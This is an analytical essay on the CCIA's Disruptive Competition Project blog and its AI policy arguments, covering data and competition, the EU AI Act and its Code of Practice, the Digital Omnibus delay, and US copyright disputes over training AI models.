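# The Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo) and its arguments on AI policy

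## Who publishes DisCo, and how it came to write about AI (2012 to 2023)

The Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo) is a technology policy blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple. CCIA started the blog in about 2012. Its posts cover antitrust, copyright and patents, trade, privacy and the European Union's rules for technology. Artificial intelligence was a minor subject for years and became a major one after large language models came into wide use.

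CCIA appears to have started the Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo) around 2012, though its own statements give only a rough date. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* places CCIA's founding, in 1972, forty years earlier. In April 2018, CCIA wrote that it had begun the blog "more than five years ago". The blog's purpose was to promote disruptive innovation (new products or business models that displace established firms) to policymakers. CCIA wrote that plenty of groups in Washington defended incumbents, and that DisCo would explain what society gains from change.

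Early DisCo posts covered subjects as varied as Twitter, a House hearing on the Internet of Things and the 2016 presidential race. A redesign in April 2018 improved the site's search and sorted posts into categories. DisCo now lists six areas of focus: competition, intellectual property, digital trade, privacy, innovation and the European Union. AI has its own category but is not one of the six. In 2018 and early 2019, DisCo filed posts in the AI category on subjects such as social media algorithms and a Federal Trade Commission hearing on competition. Later posts there include DisCo's criticism of the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety bill.

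### The association behind the blog

Companies join a trade association so that one body can speak for them on shared concerns. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that belongs to CCIA and six similar groups, says it joined them "to support our advocacy". CCIA lobbies governments in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, publishes economic studies, and runs a litigation centre that files briefs and challenges laws. In an older self-description, which appears in LegiStorm's *Computer Communications Industry Association*, CCIA said more bluntly that it works for its members, undertaking to "proactively protect and promote" their "legitimate interests" and to shape legislation together with their executives.

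CCIA describes its relationship with its members most exactly in its lawsuits. In October 2025 it sued Texas over a law that requires app stores to check their users' ages. A US court lets an association sue on its members' behalf if some members could sue in their own right, the case fits the association's purpose, and no individual member needs to take part. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) names Google, Amazon and Apple to satisfy the first condition. For the second, it cites a mission to promote open markets and to advocate for "the world's leading providers of technology products and services".

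The board has a similar make-up. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* for September 2026 included people from Google, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar, with Amazon's representative as vice chairman. Smaller and newer firms also belong to CCIA. Its Brussels office, CCIA Europe, welcomed the AI infrastructure company Nscale as a member in March 2026. Other trade groups distinguish themselves from CCIA. In a Supreme Court brief on the Texas law, ACT (2026), an association of small software developers, contrasted its own membership with one that operates the app stores.

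CCIA discloses less about its money. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues, and its lawyers stated in CCIA's *Application to Vacate Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) that it has no parent corporation. Members' dues ordinarily fund such groups. CCIA's general description of itself gives its members' combined research spending (more than $100 billion) but not its own budget or scale of dues. Critics have supplied only some of the missing information. In *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted nearly 600 groups that Amazon supported in 2022 and complained that many promoted Amazon's positions while appearing independent. Its figure of at least $10,000 was for a different association, TechNet, so it does not show what Amazon pays CCIA. The complaint about appearing independent is also weaker against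 DisCo, since CCIA names itself as the blog's creator in the FAQ.

### "Not about the actor, but the act"

By CCIA's own account, start-ups founded it after incumbents had blocked them from hardware, software and telecommunications markets, and several early members built products that depended on IBM's mainframes. In 1973 and 1974, CCIA gave the Justice Department a white paper on IBM's conduct. It later backed the government's cases against AT&T and Microsoft. CCIA presented DisCo as a continuation of that work.

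CCIA set out the blog's founding argument in the FAQ. It argued that disruption is healthy because it threatens whoever currently holds economic and political power, which prevents stagnation. It also argued that a country's laws determine whether it gets much disruption. In CCIA's view, Silicon Valley arose in the United States because American law combined "balanced" intellectual property protection with limits on the liability of intermediaries, meaning companies that carry or host what other people publish. CCIA said that firms facing obsolescence go to politicians for protection, so DisCo would push back against them and champion the disrupters, "whether they be small startups or large enterprises". Its slogan was that disruptive competition is "not about the actor, but the act".

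The argument is weakest where it judges a rule by the motives of those who want it. Threatened firms do lobby for rules that protect them, but such a rule can still remedy a real harm, so knowing who asked for it is little help in judging it. The slogan itself corrects this by focusing on what a rule does. It is also convenient for CCIA because it allows an association of very large companies to keep speaking for disruption.

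Those companies are now often the ones being challenged. In October 2023 CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress' *Brief Amici Curiae* (2023) supported motions by Amazon and its co-defendants to dismiss a Federal Trade Commission consumer protection suit over how customers joined and left the Prime subscription service. In 2026 CCIA filed in support of Apple, asking the Supreme Court to hear Apple's dispute with the games company Epic. A group can consistently believe that IBM broke the law and Apple did not. Ed Black, then CCIA's president, said at the time of the blog's redesign that antitrust "needs to be used to remedy problems" or it risks its credibility. But CCIA's side is no longer always the newcomer's side. Netflix also went from challenger to established company, and Axios' *Big Tech's shifting lobbying army* (2019) noted that Netflix had left the Internet Association for the film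 studios' lobby.

The law professors Lemley and Wansley raised a harder problem in early 2024. Their paper *Coopting Disruption* asked why no company in twenty years had commercialised a new technology in a way that threatened Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Theory suggests that start-ups should keep overtaking dominant firms, as digital cameras overtook film. Large firms have cheap capital and ready customers, but a dominant firm gains little from a new product that takes sales from its old one, as the economist Kenneth Arrow described. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that its managers also focus on the customers they already have.

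Lemley and Wansley's explanation is that the giants have learned to contain the threat from start-ups. They invest in promising ones and gain influence over them. They grant or withhold access to data and networks, and they ask for regulation that newcomers find harder to bear. If a start-up still becomes dangerous, they buy it and move its staff to their own products. Lemley and Wansley present AI as one of three technologies where this was already happening. They concede that partnership with a giant sometimes benefits both the start-up and its customers, but they think the more radical product that an independent company would have built is lost. This loss is the hardest part of their argument to prove, because nobody can observe a product that was never built.

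DisCo's premises allow an answer, but only half of it helps CCIA's members. If the act is what counts, an investment by Google or a purchase by Amazon is not suspect just because of who pays for it, and a deal that brings a new product to more people sooner is good for disruption. But DisCo also holds that incumbents improve because "the next startup is ready to knock them down", and that fear lasts only as long as the next start-up stays independent. Buying a start-up to remove the threat is the kind of act DisCo promised to oppose, as is lobbying for a rule that only large firms can afford to follow. To apply its principle consistently, the blog would have to judge deals one by one and sometimes find against the companies on its publisher's board.

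On this reading, Lemley and Wansley's position is closer to DisCo's than it looks. They would make it presumptively illegal for a dominant firm to buy a start-up that might compete with it, but the buyer could rebut that presumption. DisCo's principle contains no such presumption. Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, which decides most cases when there is little evidence about a young company's prospects.

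### Dogs, data and the first AI posts

DisCo's first AI posts came in 2017 and 2018, and several were mainly about antitrust. DisCo writers challenged "hipster antitrust", a mocking name for the view that competition law should look beyond consumer prices, and pointed to "burgeoning competition" among voice assistants. Another post, "The Global State of Artificial Intelligence", appeared the day before a White House meeting with executives from more than 30 technology companies.

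DisCo made its most substantial early argument in a June 2018 post, *Does Dog Dataset Decide Data Dominance Debate?*. It disputed the common belief, expressed in the World Economic Forum's *Why scale might be the most important factor* (2017), that large companies have an intrinsic advantage in collecting data and that data they keep to themselves are a major competitive advantage. DisCo argued that each additional piece of data adds less than the one before, so a larger dataset does not give a company an insurmountable lead.

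The post's first illustration is an opinion poll. For a question that splits voters about evenly, the usual margin of error is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Five respondents give a margin of about 44 percentage points, and a sixth brings it down to 40. At 50,000 respondents it is already 0.44 points, and another 50,000 people bring it only to 0.31. DisCo then turned to research on machine learning and online services:

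- Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, reported a test in which software learned to tell dog breeds apart. Accuracy rose with the number of training images, at a decreasing rate.
- Catherine Tucker of MIT found scant evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept past searches for a shorter time.
- Patrick Bajari, Amazon's chief economist, and colleagues found that forecasts of demand for a product improved as its sales data accumulated, again with diminishing returns.

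DisCo added that Google's samples use about 0.1% of the data it collects, and that customer data becomes outdated quickly. The post concluded that a firm's advantage comes more from better engineering than from the volume of its data.

DisCo is right that data alone do not decide everything, but its evidence proves less about competition than DisCo implied. Two of its main sources worked for companies with a direct stake in the answer, which DisCo disclosed by giving their titles. DisCo also left out that if the first observations are the most valuable, a newcomer with no data lacks the most valuable ones. The fact that data go stale can also favor large firms, because a firm with millions of daily users gets fresh data every day. Large companies also have plenty of the advantages that DisCo emphasized instead of data, such as hardware, expertise and investment.

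Generative AI later provided an unplanned test of DisCo's narrow claim. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, pointed out that the giants had been unable to use their vast stores of data to outcompete start-ups such as OpenAI and Midjourney. This is good evidence for the claim, but it leaves open whether other barriers matter more. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, asked whether newcomers in generative AI need specialised infrastructure that incumbents can ration. A start-up can have all the text it wants and still depend on a giant for computing power. The Centre for European Reform was hopeful about AI's effect on competition, provided that new AI firms have the freedom and the incentives to pursue disruptive innovation.

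### From adviser to defender

In November 2018 DisCo released a white paper and summarised it in a post, *Potential Uses of Artificial Intelligence for the Federal Government*, which treated the government as a customer for AI. DisCo wrote that machine learning might find improper payments in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes, which had lost $98 billion to fraud, waste and abuse in 2012, about a tenth of their spending. It might also predict which patients would deteriorate and help plan evacuations after an earthquake. The examples came from companies, including Aetna, Google and Philips, and some of the figures were the kind vendors use to promote their products, such as an 86% fall in cardiac arrests with a Philips monitoring system.

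DisCo recommended that the government keep revising its national AI strategy, invest in long-term research, replace old computer systems (the Pentagon still relied on one that used 8-inch floppy disks) and release its datasets. DisCo warned that without those datasets, American algorithms would lag behind those of other countries. This is in tension with the argument from five months earlier. The two can be reconciled, since public data help most where a field has none, but DisCo was more willing to call data decisive in competition between countries than between companies.

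Later evidence supports the diagnosis better than it supports the choice of examples. Stanford HAI's *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020) found that few federal agencies used AI in ways nearly as sophisticated as the private sector's, and that public-spirited technologists inside the agencies, rather than contractors, had built many of the most compelling tools. Parker (2023) told a Senate committee that a lack of overarching guidance on buying, using and managing AI was slowing its responsible adoption. DisCo's main recommendations did not include such guidance.

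President Trump signed the executive order known as the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019. It directed agencies to prioritise AI research, according to DSIAC's *The American AI Initiative*. DisCo followed with a post on how the order could be implemented. Three months before the order, the white paper had asked for investment in research, but many others were asking for the same thing. Around the same time, the blog covered a patent office event on AI and intellectual property, robots in Super Bowl advertisements, and smartphone software that threatened the business of professional photographers. DisCo returned to national strategy in 2025 with *Charting America's Course in the AI Age*, on the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

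In 2018 DisCo had wanted Washington to use more AI, but by 2023 it had begun to worry about what Washington might do to the technology. After chatbots arrived, one DisCo post described how services built on large language models had spread within a few months. The next post in the blog's innovation section, "Don't let AI Wither on the Vine", compared AI's potential to reshape society with that of the personal computer. Its title is aimed at lawmakers, and DisCo also filed it under "Congress", near posts about a Senate hearing on dominant companies and a bill that people said would end Amazon Prime.

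### Writers and readers

CCIA attributes the blog to its "technology policy experts", and the FAQ also invites outsiders to contribute, suggesting they start by commenting on posts. CCIA's *Team* is organised by field and region, with a vice president for information policy, a chief economist, managers for groups of US states and a policy staff in Brussels. DisCo's AI posts divide along similar lines. Brian McMillan now has the most say over the American positions. CCIA (2026) put him in charge of US policy development in May 2026, and he had worked on technology and AI for almost a decade before joining. His job is separate from writing the blog, and the argument in each post is primarily that of the person who signed it.

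Most signs of outside attention concern CCIA rather than DisCo. CCIA's *News* lists press mentions from early 2026, including stories about chatbot bills in Washington state and the lobbying against social media bans. Critics also address CCIA. Corporate Europe Observatory published two pieces on how large technology companies lobby over EU digital rules. *CCIA did not respond* records that the Business and Human Rights Centre invited CCIA to reply and that it declined.

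A citation of a DisCo post in an agency filing or a law review would show that someone found the post worth citing, but not that it changed anyone's mind. A congressional aide can also borrow an argument without crediting it. CCIA argues directly before courts and legislatures too, so when a lawmaker adopts one of its positions, it is nearly impossible to tell whether the blog, a brief or a meeting was the reason. In a timeline of its own history, which runs to 2019, CCIA credits court briefs, testimony and commissioned studies but includes no entry for DisCo.

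## The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice (2024 to 2026)

DisCo's writing on AI became more specific once it had a law to argue about. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sorts uses of AI into four classes by risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others (companies must mark AI-generated content, for example) and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone systems used in one of eight listed areas, such as hiring or education. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

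This scheme fits general-purpose AI (GPAI) models badly, because one model can go into thousands of products. Lawmakers therefore gave GPAI providers separate duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

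The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into concrete measures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the Code can show compliance with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) states that other companies must demonstrate compliance by different means.

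### The first draft and the 4%

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and released a first version in November 2024. DisCo responded with *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which criticized both the process and the text. Only 4% of the roughly 1,000 stakeholders taking part were GPAI developers, although developers knew the technology best and would have to apply the code. Participants had 10 days to comment. The experts then had about two weeks to review hundreds of responses before the next draft, and comments on that draft would be due over the Christmas holidays.

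DisCo's main substantive objection was to mandatory third-party assessments. It wrote that lawmakers had already rejected them, that developers had the expertise in-house and that few outside bodies could do the work in time. It also wanted better protection for trade secrets and the removal of every copyright measure that went beyond existing law. DisCo called on members of the European Parliament and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to watch over the drafting.

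The 4% figure is a poor measure of influence because participants did not vote on the text. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, also found that model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, while other participants submitted questions through an online platform, voted on each other's questions and reacted with emojis. In January 2025, Google privately made the same complaint as DisCo, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers.

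Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account needs a second source. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same channels. Caroli and Uuk (2025) defended the Code in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, but they also described workshops that admitted only model providers. They found this understandable, since the companies would have to carry out the rules, but noted that civil society got no such treatment. Developers also had the advantage that they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures.

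DisCo had a stronger case about the timetable. The European Writers Council, which opposed DisCo on copyright, also complained to the Commission that the procedure was rushed. Short deadlines probably hurt non-profits more than large developers, because many non-profits had only one or two people following the whole process.

DisCo's case against outside assessment is incomplete. A developer may well know best how to test its own model, but the usual reason for using an outside evaluator is that the developer has an interest in favourable results. DisCo also opposed easier terms for small companies, arguing that lawmakers had rejected these too and that the Act should make all models safe. The claim about lawmakers was too broad, since the final Code cites Article 56(5) of the Act as grounds for exempting small companies from some reporting. DisCo's position follows from its old slogan about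 judging the act and not the actor, but it is harder to reconcile with the blog's promise to champion start-ups, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small firm.

### Why sign a code that is stricter than the law?

DisCo responded to the third draft, of March 2025, with *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*. Its central argument is that if the optional Code demands more than the Act, companies have a reason not to sign, because signing would add burdens that non-signatories avoid. If no company uses the Code, DisCo argued, it has failed as a compliance tool. DisCo concluded that the Code must match the Act strictly, and that improvements on earlier drafts were irrelevant.

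DisCo listed many ways in which it thought the draft went too far. The draft still required external assessments, specified how to set up evaluation teams, and covered models in development that might never reach the market. It required evaluations to account for the products a model might go into, which a provider often cannot see. It also let rightsholders impose new technical protocols for opting out of data mining without involving AI developers. DisCo found "harmful manipulation" too vague as a category of risk, and complained that the related guidelines on who counts as a GPAI provider and the template for training-data summaries were not ready.

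Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, soon agreed with several of these points in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), though CCIA Europe had commissioned an earlier study from him. Ebers argued that the Act requires model evaluation with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but not an external risk assessment before release. The Act's recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing. Ebers also found no basis in the Act for making developers check whether third-party data came from a crawler that respected opt-outs. He argued that even a sensible new duty needs new legislation, because the Commission cannot amend the Act by approving a code.

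So DisCo had a good case that the draft exceeded the Act. But its conclusion that signing would therefore leave a company worse off also requires that not signing carry few burdens. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code, which would give them more predictability and less paperwork. A company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires, then persuade the regulator that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Ebers expected the Code to shape how the Commission interpreted the Act for everyone, which also weakens DisCo's argument, because a company could not then fully escape the Code by declining to sign.

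Civil society groups thought the same draft was too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that the draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy violations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. DisCo and CAIDP both judged the draft against the Act, and both can be right, because a draft can go beyond the Act on external testing and still fall short of it on discrimination.

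### The Ebers study

On 2 April 2025 DisCo turned from the Code to the Act in *Balancing AI Innovation and Regulation*, arguing that the Act is not truly risk-based because it counts the harms AI might do without weighing the benefits. In healthcare, DisCo wrote, this caution would delay or block devices that could save many lives. It added that several authorities might enforce overlapping laws against the same product. DisCo asked the Commission to revise the list of high-risk uses, consider benefits when doing so, and name a lead authority for each sector.

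Nearly every step of this argument comes from Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. DisCo praised the study without telling its readers that CCIA Europe had commissioned it. CCIA Europe disclosed this in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Ebers also acknowledges the association's support on the first page of the study, which was published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, and describes the work as independent academic research. But a reader of the blog alone would have taken Ebers for an expert with no connection to CCIA Europe. In 2018 DisCo had at least given the job titles of the company economists it relied on.

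The funding does not make the study wrong, and its arguments are more careful than DisCo's summary. In medical devices, for example, some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are much more accurate than systems whose reasoning people can follow. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh the risk from its opacity. Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. DisCo turned this uncertainty into a prediction that devices would be blocked. It also omitted Ebers's point that Article 7(2)(j) already requires the Commission to consider benefits, though only as one factor among many, when it adds or changes uses on the high-risk list.

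More importantly, DisCo also left out Ebers's conclusion that the Act regulates too little in some places, and took up only the criticism that it regulates too much in others. The Act does not apply to autonomous weapons, and it leaves care robots and health apps largely unregulated if they do not count as medical devices, even though they can affect patients' bodies and minds. As examples of overregulation, Ebers criticised a definition of AI so broad that it includes predictable software, and duties that duplicate those in data protection and machinery law.

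Ebers also doubted that weighing risks is a suitable way to protect fundamental rights, because an action either violates a right or does not, and a calculation for society as a whole can dismiss a severe harm to one person. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes this its main criticism of the Act, arguing that the Act's approach undermines effective protection of human rights. On this view, DisCo's remedy would make matters worse, since adding benefits to the calculation gives a regulator more reasons to accept a violation. DisCo's proposal makes sense for a faulty medical device, where the same patients bear the risk and get the benefit, but it is much harder to defend for a hiring system that works well for most applicants and discriminates against a few.

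### What the final Code kept and dropped

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, two months late. *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, compares it with the third draft, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The table compares DisCo's requests from both posts with these texts.

| DisCo's request | What the final Code requires | Result |
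| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop mandatory external evaluation | Independent evaluators must test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or an early search finds nobody qualified | Refused, with exceptions |
| Drop detailed rules on evaluation teams | The rules remain, with indicative qualifications such as a PhD or three years' relevant work | Largely refused |
| Leave out models still in development | Providers assess risk over a model's whole life, with lighter tests at chosen points | Refused |
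| Do not make providers account for products they cannot see | Tests must match expected use, judged by integrations that the provider plans or knows about | Partly met |
| Define "harmful manipulation" more tightly | It stays on the mandatory list, defined by its effect on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Partly met |
| Protect trade secrets | The text stresses confidentiality, and evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets | Largely met |
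| Clarify the "additional information" owed to companies that build on a model | They can ask only for what they need to understand the model and comply, normally within 14 days | Largely met |
| Remove copyright measures that go beyond the Act | Firm commitments replace "best efforts" wording | Refused, and made stricter |
| No opt-out protocols that rightsholders impose alone | Protocols must come from a standards body, or be technically workable and widely used by rightsholders | Partly met |
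| No easier terms for small firms | Small firms may give less detail in their reports | Refused |

DisCo's side did better on safety than on copyright. The drafters cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10, though mostly by merging them. They also dropped a fixed security standard meant to keep well-resourced criminal groups and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. Instead, they let each company define and justify its own security goal. DisCo had welcomed the third draft's lighter treatment of models derived from safe ones, which survived as the "similarly safe" exemption. External evaluation stayed compulsory despite talk of removing it, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted.

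CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), its statement on the day of publication, credited the drafters with a clearer safety chapter but still called it disproportionate, citing external evaluation. It said the copyright chapter had "worsened" because of complaint procedures, requirements for search engines and vague processes for new opt-outs. CCIA Europe also repeated DisCo's argument that signatories would be at a disadvantage, and asked for more time.

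The MEPs whom DisCo had wanted to intervene did so, but mostly argued against its position. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quoted Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, who said that providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code. Benifei and four other MEPs also protested about late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risk. They asked why most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted on such changes. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters compromised on fundamental rights by keeping these risks off the mandatory list but requiring developers to consider a broader set of possible risks when deciding which ones are systemic.

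Most of the large developers signed the Code. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon and Google (both CCIA members), Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that Google signed while warning that the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. It took the signatures as evidence that companies may complain about EU rules but will mostly try to comply.

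The signatures are stronger evidence against DisCo's prediction than against its legal argument. Google and Amazon may well have agreed that parts of the Code went beyond the Act and still decided that refusing to sign would be worse for them. The extra work may have been modest. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that many of these companies had already published safety frameworks, and that the leading developers' own association had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. The threat not to sign may also have helped win the concessions that made signing acceptable. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

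### The Digital Omnibus

By then the argument in Brussels was about the timetable of the whole Act. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk and GPAI rules. On 19 November the Commission proposed a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk duties but not those for GPAI models. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission explained that member states were behind with implementation and companies needed time to adapt.

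CCIA welcomed the delay and asked for more. It told Euronews that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" computing threshold for systemic risk. It had support on this point from the experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Ebers also called the threshold arbitrary, but partly because models trained with less computing power can be just as risky, which doesn't support raising it.

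CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made eight recommendations in January. The Commission had proposed applying the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, but wanted the power to bring these dates forward. CCIA Europe accepted the dates and asked lawmakers to remove the power, so that companies could plan. It also wanted a 12-month grace period for the duties to mark and label AI-generated content. The Commission had offered six months, covering only the marking duty and only systems already on the market. Several other requests proposed practical ways to address DisCo's complaint about overlapping rules. For example, CCIA Europe wanted a company that had assessed a system's risks under data protection law to be able to decide whether that assessment also satisfied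 the AI Act.

The paper also addressed the Commission's proposal to extend some of small firms' relief, such as simpler documentation, to somewhat larger companies. CCIA Europe argued that everyone should get the relief, because a provider's size does not determine how dangerous its system is. DisCo had used the same premise in 2024 to argue that nobody should get special treatment. The premise supports equal rules, but it does not show whether those rules should be strict or light. CCIA Europe's version would extend a concession for firms with few staff to Google and Amazon.

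Other trade groups also pressed for delay. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called a delay urgent because the technical standards would not be ready, and wanted lawmakers to pass it separately from other reforms. This was the best argument for postponement, because companies rely on these standards to show that a system complies, and without them each would have to guess what a regulator would accept. But postponement also meant that people assessed by stand-alone high-risk systems would go without the Act's protections for another 16 months. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, urged lawmakers not to slow down regulation of high-risk AI.

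Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. They set the high-risk duties to start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. CCIA Europe got the dates it had called appropriate, but not the 12 months it had sought for marking and labelling. Negotiators also rejected a Commission proposal to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the postponement "the bare minimum".

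DisCo's own request for a law that weighs benefits against risks made little progress. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the Commission's proposal changed timing and procedure but left the Act's risk classes and main duties unchanged. The blog seems to have played little part in this last round, in which CCIA Europe relied on position papers and press releases. DisCo's EU posts later in 2025 dealt with telecoms networks, batteries and online personalisation, and in May 2026 the only post under its "AI Act" tag was still the one from April 2025.

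## Copyright and the training of AI models (2025 and 2026)

In Brussels, DisCo argued about which opt-outs from data mining AI developers must respect. The American dispute is more basic, because no US statute settles whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Training requires copies. A developer downloads the works, stores them in a dataset and copies them again as the model learns. Owners control copying, so a developer without a licence needs a defence. The main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, and the developer has to prove that it applies. Courts weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

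- **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A model that corrects grammar does something a novel does not, while a model that writes novels is a closer case.
- **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones, and training datasets usually contain both.
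- **The amount copied.** Developers ordinarily copy entire works.
- **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** This factor has caused the most disagreement about AI.

DisCo first took up the question when AI-generated works were mostly translations, music and poetry. *Fair Use, Artificial Intelligence, and Creativity*, a post for a campaign called Copyright Week, cited five appeals court rulings that had allowed mass copying for image search engines, a plagiarism checker and searchable collections of scanned books. It concluded that the law needed no change. Unlike generative AI, none of these products wrote anything, a difference rightsholders have relied on ever since.

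The post also argued that works made by AI alone should get no copyright, because software needs no financial incentive to create. It added that AI can quickly produce "an enormous array of works". The US Copyright Office later based its most disputed argument on the same observation.

### DisCo's two posts on the Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office advises Congress and registers copyrights, but it does not decide cases. On 9 May 2025 it released a "pre-publication" report on AI training, less than 24 hours before the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, as the law firm Manatt noted in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*.

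DisCo's *Ingesting the U.S. Copyright Office's AI Report* summarises the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). DisCo correctly reported that the Office wanted courts to decide case by case, preferred voluntary licensing and saw no need yet for legislation. But it also wrote that the Office considered training "generally not transformative", whereas the Office wrote that training a foundation model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". The Office compared copies of *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails, and found it hard not to see a transformation.

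The mistake may come from a passage in which the Office rejected the stronger claim that training is always transformative because it ignores the expression in a work. The Office answered that models absorb how writers choose and arrange their words, "the essence of linguistic expression", but DisCo applied the word "essence" to a model's outputs. The error looks like carelessness rather than spin, because it made the report seem worse for CCIA's members than it was. CCIA (2025) had read the report correctly in a statement on 12 May, which welcomed the Office's acknowledgement that training can be fair use.

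In the Office's own view, how transformative a model is depends on what it is for. A model that moderates content is highly transformative. A music model that produces new recordings for the same listeners is "at best, modestly transformative", and a model tuned to draw characters from a particular animated series is hardly transformative.

DisCo's other post, *Generating Nonsense*, accepted the conclusion that no legislation was necessary and attacked most of the reasoning. It made four main arguments.

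### Is the use training, or what the model is for?

DisCo's first argument is that a court should assess the use of books to train a multi-purpose model, and leave what the model later produces to separate cases. It inferred this from a 2023 Supreme Court ruling about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Decades after Warhol made the portrait, the Warhol Foundation licensed it to a magazine. The Court assessed that licence, not the making of the portrait, and found that it served much the same purpose as the photograph. The same copying can therefore be fair for one purpose but not another.

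*Warhol* is an awkward precedent for this argument, because the Court looked at what the Foundation eventually did with the image. The Copyright Office drew the opposite lesson, that training is rarely a developer's ultimate purpose. It pointed out that in the Google Books case, which DisCo also cites, the court considered the search service that the scans made possible, not only the scanning. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, likewise told the Office that nobody could consider the purpose of generative AI "in a vacuum of 'training'".

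DisCo makes a stronger argument when it says that a general model has many purposes, so a court should not judge it by its least defensible one. It also wanted courts to count filters that block infringing output in a developer's favor, and the Copyright Office agreed where the filters are effective.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assessed each kind of copying separately. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, he called training on books to produce new text "spectacularly" transformative, and also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept as a permanent library. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him calling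 such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", though his decision did not depend on so broad a rule. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. Separating the uses, as DisCo recommends, protected the training but left the company open to liability for how it had obtained the books, a risk that *Generating Nonsense* does not discuss.

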